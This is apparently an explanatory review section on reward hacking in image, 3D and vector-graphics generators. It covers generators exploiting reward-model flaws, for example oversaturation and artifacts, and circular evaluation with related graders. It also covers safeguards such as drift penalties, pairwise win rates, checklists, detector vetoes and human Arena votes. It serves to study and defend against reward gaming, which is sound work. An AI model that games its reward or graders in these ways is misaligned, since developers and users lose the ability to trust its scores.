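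Training also searches through far more outputs than a test contains. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to write vector graphics, which are pictures stored as drawing code. The VLM writes 64 drawings for each input, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With 32 inputs per step and 500 steps, it scores about a million drawings. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 drawings would turn up about 100 times, even if training never made it more common.

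Reinforcement learning needs only the scores, so they can come from an object detector or a VLM's written answer. But the generator has to produce an overrated output by chance before the algorithm can reinforce it. Methods that follow the reward model's gradient, such as ReFL, can move toward overrated outputs without sampling them first, and the gradient may lead to patterns no rater ever saw. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that training on the reward model's gradient is more prone to reward hacking for this reason. The hypothesis sounds plausible, but their experiments use only reinforcement learning and can't test it.

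### Training Janus-Pro on four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked the rewards it was not being trained on. One run used HPS, a preference score from the HPSv2 line. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checked for the objects in the prompt. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the last combined HPS with the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of the generator instead of the 1-billion-parameter one. They plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its metrics begin to collapse soon afterwards.

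Each run mainly raised scores similar to the reward it was trained on. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic predictor's score, but lowered the scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains.

None of PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward rose consistently in any run. The PickScore result is evidence that the HPS run in particular didn't produce images that people like better. HPS and PickScore both learned from people's votes, so PickScore should have reflected at least some of any such improvement.

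HPS training, with or without the detector, produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes built around one object. All four runs produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers found these by looking at samples and don't report how often they occur.

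It is less clear that training caused the artifacts. Hong and colleagues treat them as a universal form of reward hacking, but a reward that overlooks artifacts could leave in place the ones Janus-Pro already made. The small generator's score on an automatic measure of how faithful images are to reality, from the benchmark EvalAlign, barely changed, going from 0.764 before training to between 0.756 and 0.784 after each of the four runs.

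The larger generator's HPS run shows the clearest damage. GPT-4o rated its images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. The aesthetics rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. This fits the definition of reward hacking if realism and consistency are part of the goal. The small generator improved on all three measures in all four runs. A weak generator may still find it easier to raise its score by making better images than by exploiting the reward model's errors.

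### Clean and flawed images

To test whether reward models detect artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. The table shows how many times each evaluator scored the clean image higher, and its accuracy counting ties as half correct.

| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
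|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor gave the higher score to the flawed image more often than chance would easily explain, so a generator trained on it might learn to produce artifacts.

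The detector and ORM fail differently, by giving both images the same score on more than 70% of pairs, which leaves the training algorithm no basis for favouring either image. When their scores differed, they were correct about three-quarters of the time. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both images the top score of 1.0 and ORM gave both 0.0. HPS gave the flawed image 0.299 and the clean one 0.280, which is worse for training than a tie because it rewards the flaw.

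An ordinary preference test would hardly reveal that a reward model ignores artifacts if artifacts decide the vote in only a few of the test's pairs. Training a generator on that model then produces images with attractive composition and colour, and artifacts increasingly become the difference between good images and bad ones.

### What ArtifactReward changed

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' attempt to fill the gap. It asks a general VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

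$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The VLM's weights stay fixed, and only the question changes. Starting from a one-line question, an automatic procedure collects images that the VLM misclassifies and prompts a language model to explain the errors and rewrite the question. The procedure keeps the versions that best predict the human labels and repeats the cycle. One optimised question tells the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate style.

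Hong and colleagues say that about 200 labelled images are enough for this. They don't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so the 80% figure may be too high.

They then trained Janus-Pro again with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the small generator on WISE, without and with ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
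|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Detector | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |

Realism rose in every run, but aesthetics fell in both runs that included HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The trade-off was sharper in the larger generator's HPS run, where realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661 and aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. People would need to vote on the images to show whether they accept this trade-off, and some might well prefer the brighter ones.

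No people rated the final images. GPT-4o graded them, as did two benchmarks, EvalAlign and LMM4LMM, which use fine-tuned models as judges. ArtifactReward is also a VLM that checks for realism, so if it and GPT-4o overlook the same distortions, a generator could learn to make only those and still score better with both. Hong and colleagues say the sample images look cleaner, but their evidence on how many artifacts remain comes from models. The people who labelled the 202 pairs would have been well suited to count the artifacts.

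### 3D assets

Many text-to-3D methods optimise each asset separately, so the reward model's errors can shape an asset even if the generator guiding the optimisation never changes. In score distillation, the algorithm renders a view of the asset, adds noise, and has a text-to-image generator predict that noise. It uses the difference between the predicted and actual noise to change the asset so that its views look more like pictures of the prompt. A reward model can also guide these changes.

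Zhang and colleagues tried this with 3DGen-Score and the generator MVDream. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} - \lambda\, r$$

where $r$ is 3DGen-Score's average over its five criteria and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A low weight changed little, a moderate one gave cleaner assets, and a high one brought signs of collapse. This makes sense, because the text-to-image generator is what keeps the views looking like natural pictures, and a large weight drowns it out. The evidence on the weight is one prompt, some chairs around a table, which the researchers judged by eye. They report no scores for the collapsing asset, so it isn't known whether 3DGen-Score rated it higher than the better-looking ones.

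*Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a similar overshoot. At each step, the method adds two different noises to a rendered view of the asset and uses the text-to-image generator to estimate the clean picture from each noisy version. It scores both estimates with a reward model, usually HPSv2.1, and moves the asset towards the better one and away from the other. The reward model's gradient never acts on the asset directly, but it does adjust a text vector that represents what the picture should avoid, at a speed set by the learning rate.

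The table gives results for 40 difficult prompts. HPSv2.1 guided the two versions of Preference Score Distillation, while ImageReward, PickScore and the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) were used only for evaluation. DreamDPO is an earlier method that Leng and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream alone | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 8.39 |
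| DreamDPO | 0.19 | −0.70 | 19.15 | 8.58 |
| Preference Score Distillation | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 10.12 |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.24 | −0.49 | 19.85 | 9.98 |

The higher learning rate raised the HPSv2.1 score and lowered the other three. Leng and colleagues also show an asset that it visibly spoiled, and they call this reward hacking. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but the pattern is what we would expect if the method had started to exploit HPSv2.1's errors. All three graders still rated these assets above MVDream's, so the higher rate lost only part of the gain.

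Leng and colleagues also compared their method with DreamReward, whose assets got high scores but had visible artifacts. DreamReward follows the gradient of Reward3D, a reward model fine-tuned from ImageReward, and Leng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reward hacking caused by this gradient. Reward models learn from clean images, but early in the process the algorithm can give them only rough estimates of the image behind heavy noise. The gradient computed from such an estimate may point in a useless direction, and it affects every pixel.

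One comparison supports them. On 200 prompts, they ran their own method with Reward3D, the reward model DreamReward uses, so that the two methods differed mainly in how they used the score to change the asset. The ImageReward scores were almost equal, at 1.80 for their method and 1.78 for DreamReward. But when a VLM answered questions about whether each asset matched its prompt, their assets scored 90.6 and DreamReward's scored 74.4.

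The evidence on shape is weaker. Leng and colleagues measured geometric consistency, the share of pixels where the asset's real surface direction lies within 23 degrees of the direction another model infers from the picture. A wrinkle painted on a smooth surface should lower this share. DreamReward reached 70.4% and their method reached 81.0%. Their method used HPSv2.1 in this comparison, so the gap may come from the reward model as well as the gradient.

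They also had people vote on 30 pairs of videos, with 24 participants according to the main text and 23 according to the appendix. People preferred their method to MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward. This is evidence that the higher scores correspond to differences people can see, though 30 pairs are few and the vote can't show which part of the method helped.

### A shortcut in vector graphics

How much a generator can exploit its reward depends on the task. When the vector-graphics generator is given an image as input, Rodriguez and colleagues can compare its drawing with that image pixel by pixel. A drawing that closely matches the image is a good one, so the generator has little to exploit.

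The length reward is meant to discourage bloated code. A drawing gets full marks for length if its code is at most half as long as the reference code, and 0.75 if the two are equally long. On its own, this would reward the generator for leaving things out. The pixel comparison penalizes omissions, but the total reward is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in brevity can outweigh a missing detail.

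When the input is text, there is no target picture, so Rodriguez and colleagues use CLIP's similarity between the prompt and the drawing, together with a VLM judge. CLIP responds to words written in a picture as well as to the objects in it, and vector graphics have a command for text. A generator could therefore raise its score by writing "a red bicycle" across the canvas instead of drawing one. A VLM judge might also count this as a match, unless its instructions rule out captions. A developer can check for this by removing all text commands from the drawings and scoring them again. If the scores fall sharply on prompts that don't ask for lettering, the generator has learned to raise its score by writing words.

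### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the reward model used to train a generator, or a closely related model, also scores the generator's output. The scores then include any errors in the reward model that the generator learned to exploit.

Suppose that training raises the reward model's score by 1 point, of which 0.3 is real improvement and 0.7 is exploited error. If a share $\rho$ of that error carries over to the grader, the grader reports

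$$0.3 + 0.7\rho$$

The same model as grader has $\rho = 1$ and reports the full point. A related model with $\rho = 0.6$ reports 0.72, more than twice the real gain. A grader with unrelated errors reports 0.3. If the grader's bias runs the opposite way, $\rho$ is negative, and at −0.5 the grader would report a slight decline although the outputs had improved. (The numbers are invented, and developers can't normally observe $\rho$.)

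*DreamDPO* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoided the plainest form of this by grading its results with ImageReward and GPT-4V rather than HPSv2, the reward model used in training. HPSv2 ranks two noisy versions of a rendered view, and the method pushes the asset away from the lower-ranked one only if the score gap is large enough. On 110 prompts, DreamDPO raised MVDream's ImageReward score from −0.58 to −0.35. In GPTEval3D comparisons, GPT-4V rated it 105 Elo points above MVDream overall, which implies a 65% win rate.

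ImageReward is only partly independent of HPSv2, because both were trained on hired raters' votes on images from early generators and both score one image at a time. Zhou and colleagues averaged ImageReward's score over 120 views of each asset, but this doesn't penalise an asset for having a face on every side. GPT-4V is a better check, since it wasn't trained on those votes and assesses several views together, but its agreement with people on 3D assets is too limited for it to replace human votes.

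Leng and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain. In their table above, DreamDPO scores slightly below MVDream on ImageReward and PickScore, and even on HPSv2.1, a version of the reward model that guided DreamDPO. They used the 40 prompts on which MVDream had its lowest PickScores, which should have made MVDream easy to beat. But DreamDPO was a rival to their own method, and it might have done better with other settings. Given both sets of results, it is uncertain whether DreamDPO improves on MVDream at all.

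The fullest evidence on circular grading comes from *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of an image. The study used nine evaluators both to train the generator and to grade its results. For each training image, the generator made 16 candidates, and one evaluator picked the best and the worst. The generator then learned to make results like the best more likely and results like the worst less likely. This method is milder than reinforcement learning on scores because the evaluator judges one fixed batch, so the generator can't repeatedly adjust its output to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

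All nine evaluators graded every trained generator, and GPT-4 served as an outside judge. The table shows some of the results for two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on the BrushBench benchmark.

| Generator | Trained on | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | PickScore | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | Nothing | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
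| FLUX.1 Fill | Nothing | 27.48 | 6.06 | 22.33 | 83.9 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.61 | 6.18 | 22.36 | 84.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.53 | 6.11 | 22.34 | 84.2 |

The ranking of BrushNet versions depends on which model grades them. HPSv2 ranks the version trained on HPSv2 first and the version trained on PickScore last, below the generator trained on neither. PickScore ranks the PickScore-trained version first. GPT-4 also favors that version, by 2.8 points.

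The newer HPSv3 does not provide an independent check on a version of BrushNet trained on HPSv2. It also scores that version well above the others, and training on PickScore does not raise BrushNet's HPSv3 score. A newer reward model that favors similar images can repeat the older one's mistakes even though it predicts votes more accurately.

Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to opposite biases in the two reward models. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright light, vivid colours and busy compositions, and PickScore does the reverse. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so training on HPSv2 exaggerates a fault while training on PickScore corrects it. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and GPT-4 rates its HPSv2-trained version above its PickScore-trained version. Even PickScore scores the HPSv2-trained version higher, by a tiny margin. The best reward model for training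 therefore seems to depend on the generator's existing biases, and tests of agreement on a fixed set of images cannot show this dependence.

Shen and colleagues also trained both generators on randomly chosen pairs, which gives a rough baseline for judging the other results. Random training changed GPT-4's rating by 0.2 points for BrushNet and 0.4 for FLUX.1 Fill. Training BrushNet on PickScore raised the rating by 3.3 points, far more than the random change. Training FLUX.1 Fill on HPSv2 raised it by 0.8, only about twice the random change, so the evidence that the best reward model to train on differs between generators is much weaker for FLUX.1 Fill.

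The random runs also cast doubt on Shen and colleagues' conclusion that CLIPScore and VQAScore are unreliable graders. That conclusion rests on cases where training on one of these models sometimes failed to raise its own score. For FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench, CLIPScore fell from 26.244 to 26.233 after training on CLIPScore and to 26.239 after random training. A change that small may mean only that the training was too gentle to move the score. When training on a reward model does raise its own score, as with HPSv2 for BrushNet, the optimisation has worked, but the images are not necessarily better.

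## Safeguards during training, and a test with live human votes

Most safeguards against reward hacking either restrict how the generator can change or make the reward harder to exploit. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from VLM judges and benchmarks, which have their own errors. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also entered their trained generators on Arena, the public voting site that their company runs.

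### Penalties for drift

The usual training objective penalises drift with a KL divergence, which is large when the trained generator often makes images that the original rarely made. If the original oversaturates one image in 10,000 and the trained generator oversaturates half of them, the divergence is 3.9. If 10% of the original's images were watercolours and training cuts this to 0.1%, the divergence is only 0.10. The penalty therefore discourages new flaws much more strongly than the loss of an old style.

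Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the relative size of the two penalties. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a method called DDRL, which penalises the generator for no longer making the kinds of image found in a set of training data. If the original's mix of images stands in for that data, the penalty is 0.69 for the oversaturation and 0.37 for the lost watercolours. Liu and colleagues report that DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations, but give no figure for how much it improved the images.

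Both penalties also discourage drift that people would like. GARDO, another method in the survey, tries to reduce this problem by adding a penalty only where the reward model's score is uncertain. It also updates the reference generator during training so that the trained generator can keep changing.

A small penalty isn't enough by itself. Ban and colleagues used one throughout, with a weight of 0.0001 for the generator FLUX.2-dev and 0.001 for Ideogram-4. Both generators still got worse at following prompts or lost to their original versions when trained on preference alone.

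### Early stopping

A developer can also stop training before the images deteriorate, but people or another evaluator must judge when to stop, because the training score won't show it. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, its images became heavily oversaturated at around step 160, while the HPSv2 score kept rising.

Ban and colleagues saved a copy of each generator every 30 training steps up to step 150 and reported the copy that did best under a VLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, even the first copy lost to the original model more often than it won, so stopping early could limit the damage but not produce an improvement.

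Choosing the best copy also slightly inflates its measured win rate. The win rates come from 1,000 prompts and have a standard error of about 1.3 points. If all five copies were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one's win rate would look about 1.5 points higher than it is. The real inflation is probably smaller, since all five copies are tested with the same prompts and original images.

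### Combining reward models

Adding up the scores of several reward models helps when their errors differ. Wang and colleagues compared several rewards for training FLUX.1-dev. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow prompts, and the other three columns show scores from reward models not used in the training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic predictor |
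|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 lowered the UniGenBench score by 2.5 points. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 recovered that loss but gained only another 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues say the addition reduced the visible reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

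Training with more rewards can still fail. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the recipe released for DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method. The recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds rewards for correct objects and legible text at some stages. Gemini preferred the trained model to the original in only 29% of comparisons. Ban and colleagues ran this rival recipe themselves, and a version tuned for FLUX.2-dev might have done better.

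Rewards also need similar scales before they are added. If one reward model's scores vary by 2 points across a batch of images and another's by 0.02, differences in their sum come almost entirely from the first model. Ban and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each reward's batch average and dividing by its standard deviation before adding. The remaining drawback is the extra computation, since every reward model has to score every image.

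### Pairwise wins in place of scores

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, makes a group of images for one prompt and converts each image's score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A tiny difference that may be noise therefore affects the generator as much as a large one. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

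Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

where $G$ is the number of images and the sum counts how many of the others image $x_i$ beats. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps because win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. But GRPO then divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, which cancels the wider spread. If the comparisons give a consistent ranking, the four images above have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

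Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score. If the reward model overrates the fourth image and gives it 0.400, its advantage under ordinary GRPO rises to 1.73, and the advantages of the other three are almost equal, between −0.60 and −0.55. With win rates, its advantage stays at 1.34, and those of the other three are further apart. But the overrated image still wins, so the generator can still learn to exploit the error.

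Pref-GRPO scored 5.8 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward's scores, but it also used a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares the two images in a pair directly. To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the model, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which gained 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, so most of the measured benefit seems to come from the better reward model. They conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, and their sample images do show less of the dark style that training on UnifiedReward's scores produced.

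With eight images per prompt, the comparisons increased the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With sixteen, the time rose from 5 to 22 seconds, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Pref-GRPO tolerates some errors in the comparisons. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random flips are an easy test, though, because a generator can exploit only errors that follow a pattern.

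### Graders kept out of training

Using a held-out evaluator avoids the most obvious kind of circular evaluation, but three held-out evaluators failed to detect the damage in the HPSv2 run. After FLUX.1-dev was trained with HPSv2 as the reward, its scores from PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose, while its scores on both tests of prompt following fell. All three evaluators, like HPSv2, were trained on people's choices or ratings. A different kind of test, such as counting the requested objects, is more likely to detect the problem.

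Even two tests of instruction following can disagree about whether training helped. When Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, its UniGenBench++ score fell, but its score on the short prompts of TIIF rose from 65.3 to 68.8.

A held-out grader also loses its independence with use. If a developer keeps choosing training settings based on the same grader's scores, the generator gradually adapts to that grader's errors, even though no training run uses those scores directly.

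### Five million votes, and worse prompt following

Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million pairwise votes, far more than earlier teams had. Arena's visitors cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Before training, the team removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. The reward model is a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, with an added linear layer that outputs a Bradley-Terry score. During training, the team slightly altered the brightness, contrast and colour of every image and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such details.

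They used it to train two open generators, FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs and Ideogram-4 from Ideogram, and repeated the runs with PickScore as the reward. VLM judges then compared each trained generator with its original, seeing every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained version when preference was the training reward.

| Generator | Preference reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
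|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena's model | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena's model | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

None of the eight results is clearly above one half, even though all the Ideogram-4 runs were helped by an extra reward for rendering requested text correctly. On FLUX.2-dev, the two judges disagree about which reward model is better. Their results for Arena's model differ by 9 points, well outside the margins of error of about 2.5 points each.

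Gemini's separate verdicts show that the problem on FLUX.2-dev was following the prompt. The version trained on Arena's model fell behind the original there, and the gap widened as training continued, though it stayed level or ahead on looks. Su and colleagues had described the same weakness in reward models trained on far fewer votes.

### Checklists for what should and shouldn't be there

Ban and colleagues added a checklist reward that measures how much of the requested content an image contains. A VLM splits each training prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and records which ones depend on others. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers them for every image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. One prompt asks for a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, which gives 16 questions. An image whose skulls are too large loses one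 of the 16 points, while an image with no skulls loses three, because the questions about their size and their place in the mandala automatically count as "no".

The checklist is a poor reward on its own: FLUX.2-dev trained only on it produced images with washed-out detail, and Gemini preferred them to the original model's only 36.6% of the time. Combining the checklist with Arena's preference model, a recipe called Arena-T2I-Hard, raised this to 58.9%. It also encouraged the generator to insert objects that made the requested ideas easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse.

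A second checklist therefore has questions about things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery behind a logo meant to have no background. If this reward applied to every prompt, it would penalize harmless additions, because someone who types "cat in red moccasins" has left the setting to the generator. So another VLM labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist counts only for strict prompts, which make up 3,140 of the 10,000 used in training.

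With Gemini as the judge, this gate raised FLUX.2-dev's win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 after training with Arena's model, and from 0.520 to 0.581 after training with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gain was large for PickScore but almost zero for Arena's model. Two authors labelled 400 prompts as strict or not strict, and their labels matched the VLM's for 89.5% of them. The VLM classified 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict as not strict, so the gate probably switches the second checklist off for some users who wanted exactly what they typed.

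With Gemini as the judge, adding the gated checklist raised scores on Arena-T2I-Hard by 7.1 points with Arena's reward model and 4.9 with PickScore, according to the paper's text, but its table gives gains of 5.3 and 0.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gain was larger with PickScore (7.4 points) than with Arena's model (0.4). The checklist appears to help, but how much depends on the judge and the reward model.

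These checks take a lot of compute. Each training step produces 1,152 images. At 18 questions per image, the first checklist alone adds up to about 21,000 questions per step, although the judge can skip any that depend on a question the image has already failed. The runs used 32 processors for FLUX.2-dev and 64 for Ideogram-4.

### A veto on the preference reward

Ban and colleagues then audited 205 failures of the best FLUX.2-dev version so far and found two recurring faults. Some images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, like strings of letters on a napkin. Others drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow. They don't report how many of the 205 had each fault.

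Each fault has its own detector. One uses the VLM to check whether the image contains garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other uses the VLM to judge whether the new image looks more photorealistic than one that the original generator made from the same prompt. The VLM compares the pair in both orders. This second detector applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. If $z$ is an image's normalised preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

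$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector flags an image, a positive preference reward, such as 1.2, drops to 0, while a negative one, such as −0.5, stays the same. An image that isn't flagged keeps its reward, with no bonus. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of $\bar z$ and the normalised checklist rewards, so a flagged image can still earn points for containing what the prompt asked for.

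An alternative to the veto is to add points to the reward when an image passes the detectors. With Arena's model, added points gave a win rate of 0.526, as judged by Gemini, and the veto gave 0.635. With PickScore, the figures were 0.419 and 0.571. Ban and colleagues explain that the generator can exploit the added points by passing the detectors without making a better image.

Normalisation may be another reason, if the added reward was normalised like the others. Suppose the detectors flag 5% of images. A clean image then gains 0.23 points and a flagged one loses 4.4, more than it could usually regain from all the other rewards combined. One false alarm would therefore make the generator avoid a good image. The veto, by contrast, can remove only the points the preference reward gave. The experiment doesn't show which explanation matters more.

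The veto worked better than the added reward, but no better than leaving the detectors out. The win rate was 0.642 without detectors and 0.635 with the veto, a difference well within the margin of error. The two versions often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but they had only 92 of those prompts in common. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto version's wins and 3% of the other's, which suggests that the text detector worked but something else got worse.

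Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weight changes from the two training runs. The merged generator reached 0.660 with Arena's model and 0.626 with PickScore. Merging two copies from the same run gave 0.644 and 0.561, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards. But with Arena's model, the merged generator's lead over the version without detectors is within the margin of error.

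### More votes, fewer prompts

To measure what the 5 million votes contributed, Ban and colleagues repeated the training without detectors, using copies of the reward model saved partway through its own training. The win rate under Gemini was 0.537 after about 10,000 pairs, 0.607 after 100,000, 0.611 after 500,000 and 0.642 after all of them. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 pairs. The saved copies also had less training overall, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

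More votes don't always produce a better reward model. PickScore was trained on nearly 584,000 examples and scored 0.581 with the same recipe, less than Arena's model scored after 100,000 pairs. PickScore is a much smaller model, and its votes concern images from 2023 and earlier.

A developer without Arena's data can still get much of the improvement. With PickScore and 1,000 training prompts, which Ban and colleagues plan to release, the merged generator reached 0.615. Using more prompts can reduce the win rate, which was 3.6 points lower with 100,000 unfiltered prompts than with the 10,000 filtered ones.

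### The judges and the voters

Visitors to Arena compared the trained generators with others on the site without knowing which was which. The merged FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 Elo points, 69 more than the original's 1133. Ideogram-4, trained with the preference reward and checklists but without detectors, gained 19.5 points and reached 1223.5, above every other open generator on the site in early September 2026. The expected win rates in the table come from applying the Elo formula to these gains and don't appear in the paper. The judges' figures are for the versions trained with Arena's reward model.

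| Trained generator | Elo gain | Win rate implied by votes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, no detectors | 57.5 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| FLUX.2-dev, merged | 69 | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Ideogram-4, no detectors | 19.5 | 53% | 55% | 62% |

People and both judges rate all three above the originals. Gemini overstates the improvement in FLUX.2-dev by about 6 points and in Ideogram-4 by about 2. GPT-5.4 slightly understates the improvement in FLUX.2-dev and overstates it in Ideogram-4 by 9 points. A correction for a judge's error on one generator would therefore be wrong for the other.

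The comparison is rough because the judges saw trained and original images side by side, while the Elo scores come from votes against many opponents. The prompts also differed, and the choice of prompts clearly matters. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini preferred the merged FLUX.2-dev 60% of the time instead of 66%.

The Elo scores are also uncertain, with margins of 14 points for the original FLUX.2-dev and 13 for the merged one. If these are independent 95% margins, the gain is between about 50 and 88 points (a win rate of 57% to 62%) for FLUX.2-dev and between about 6 and 33 points (51% to 55%) for Ideogram-4. The 12-point difference between the two FLUX.2-dev versions is too small to show that the detectors and the merging helped with voters.

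Live human voters judged only the successful recipes. The evidence that training on preference alone fails, that the gate helps, and that the veto works better than the added reward comes from VLM judges. Every result also comes from a single random seed, so a second run might change the smaller differences.

All six authors work at Arena, which runs the leaderboard and supplied the votes for the reward model. The final votes were new, so the generator couldn't score well merely by exploiting errors in the reward model that people don't share. But both the training prompts and the training votes came from the site's users, so the gain may be smaller with people who type other prompts or like other images. Cho-Jui Hsieh, one of the authors, also co-wrote the papers on ArtifactReward and AutoRubric-T2I, so much of the evidence for adding written criteria to a reward comes from overlapping teams.

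### When to collect new votes

A developer should first have people vote on a random sample of pairs, then use prediction-powered inference to measure and correct the automatic evaluator's error on the generator being tested. Gemini's error was about 6 points for both versions of FLUX.2-dev, so it may be reasonable to reuse this measurement for later versions of the same generator trained with similar rewards. But two versions are limited evidence, so the developer should still collect votes before a release.

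New human votes are needed for each new generator, because the judges' errors differed between FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They are also needed after a major change to the training reward, because it gives the generator different errors to exploit.

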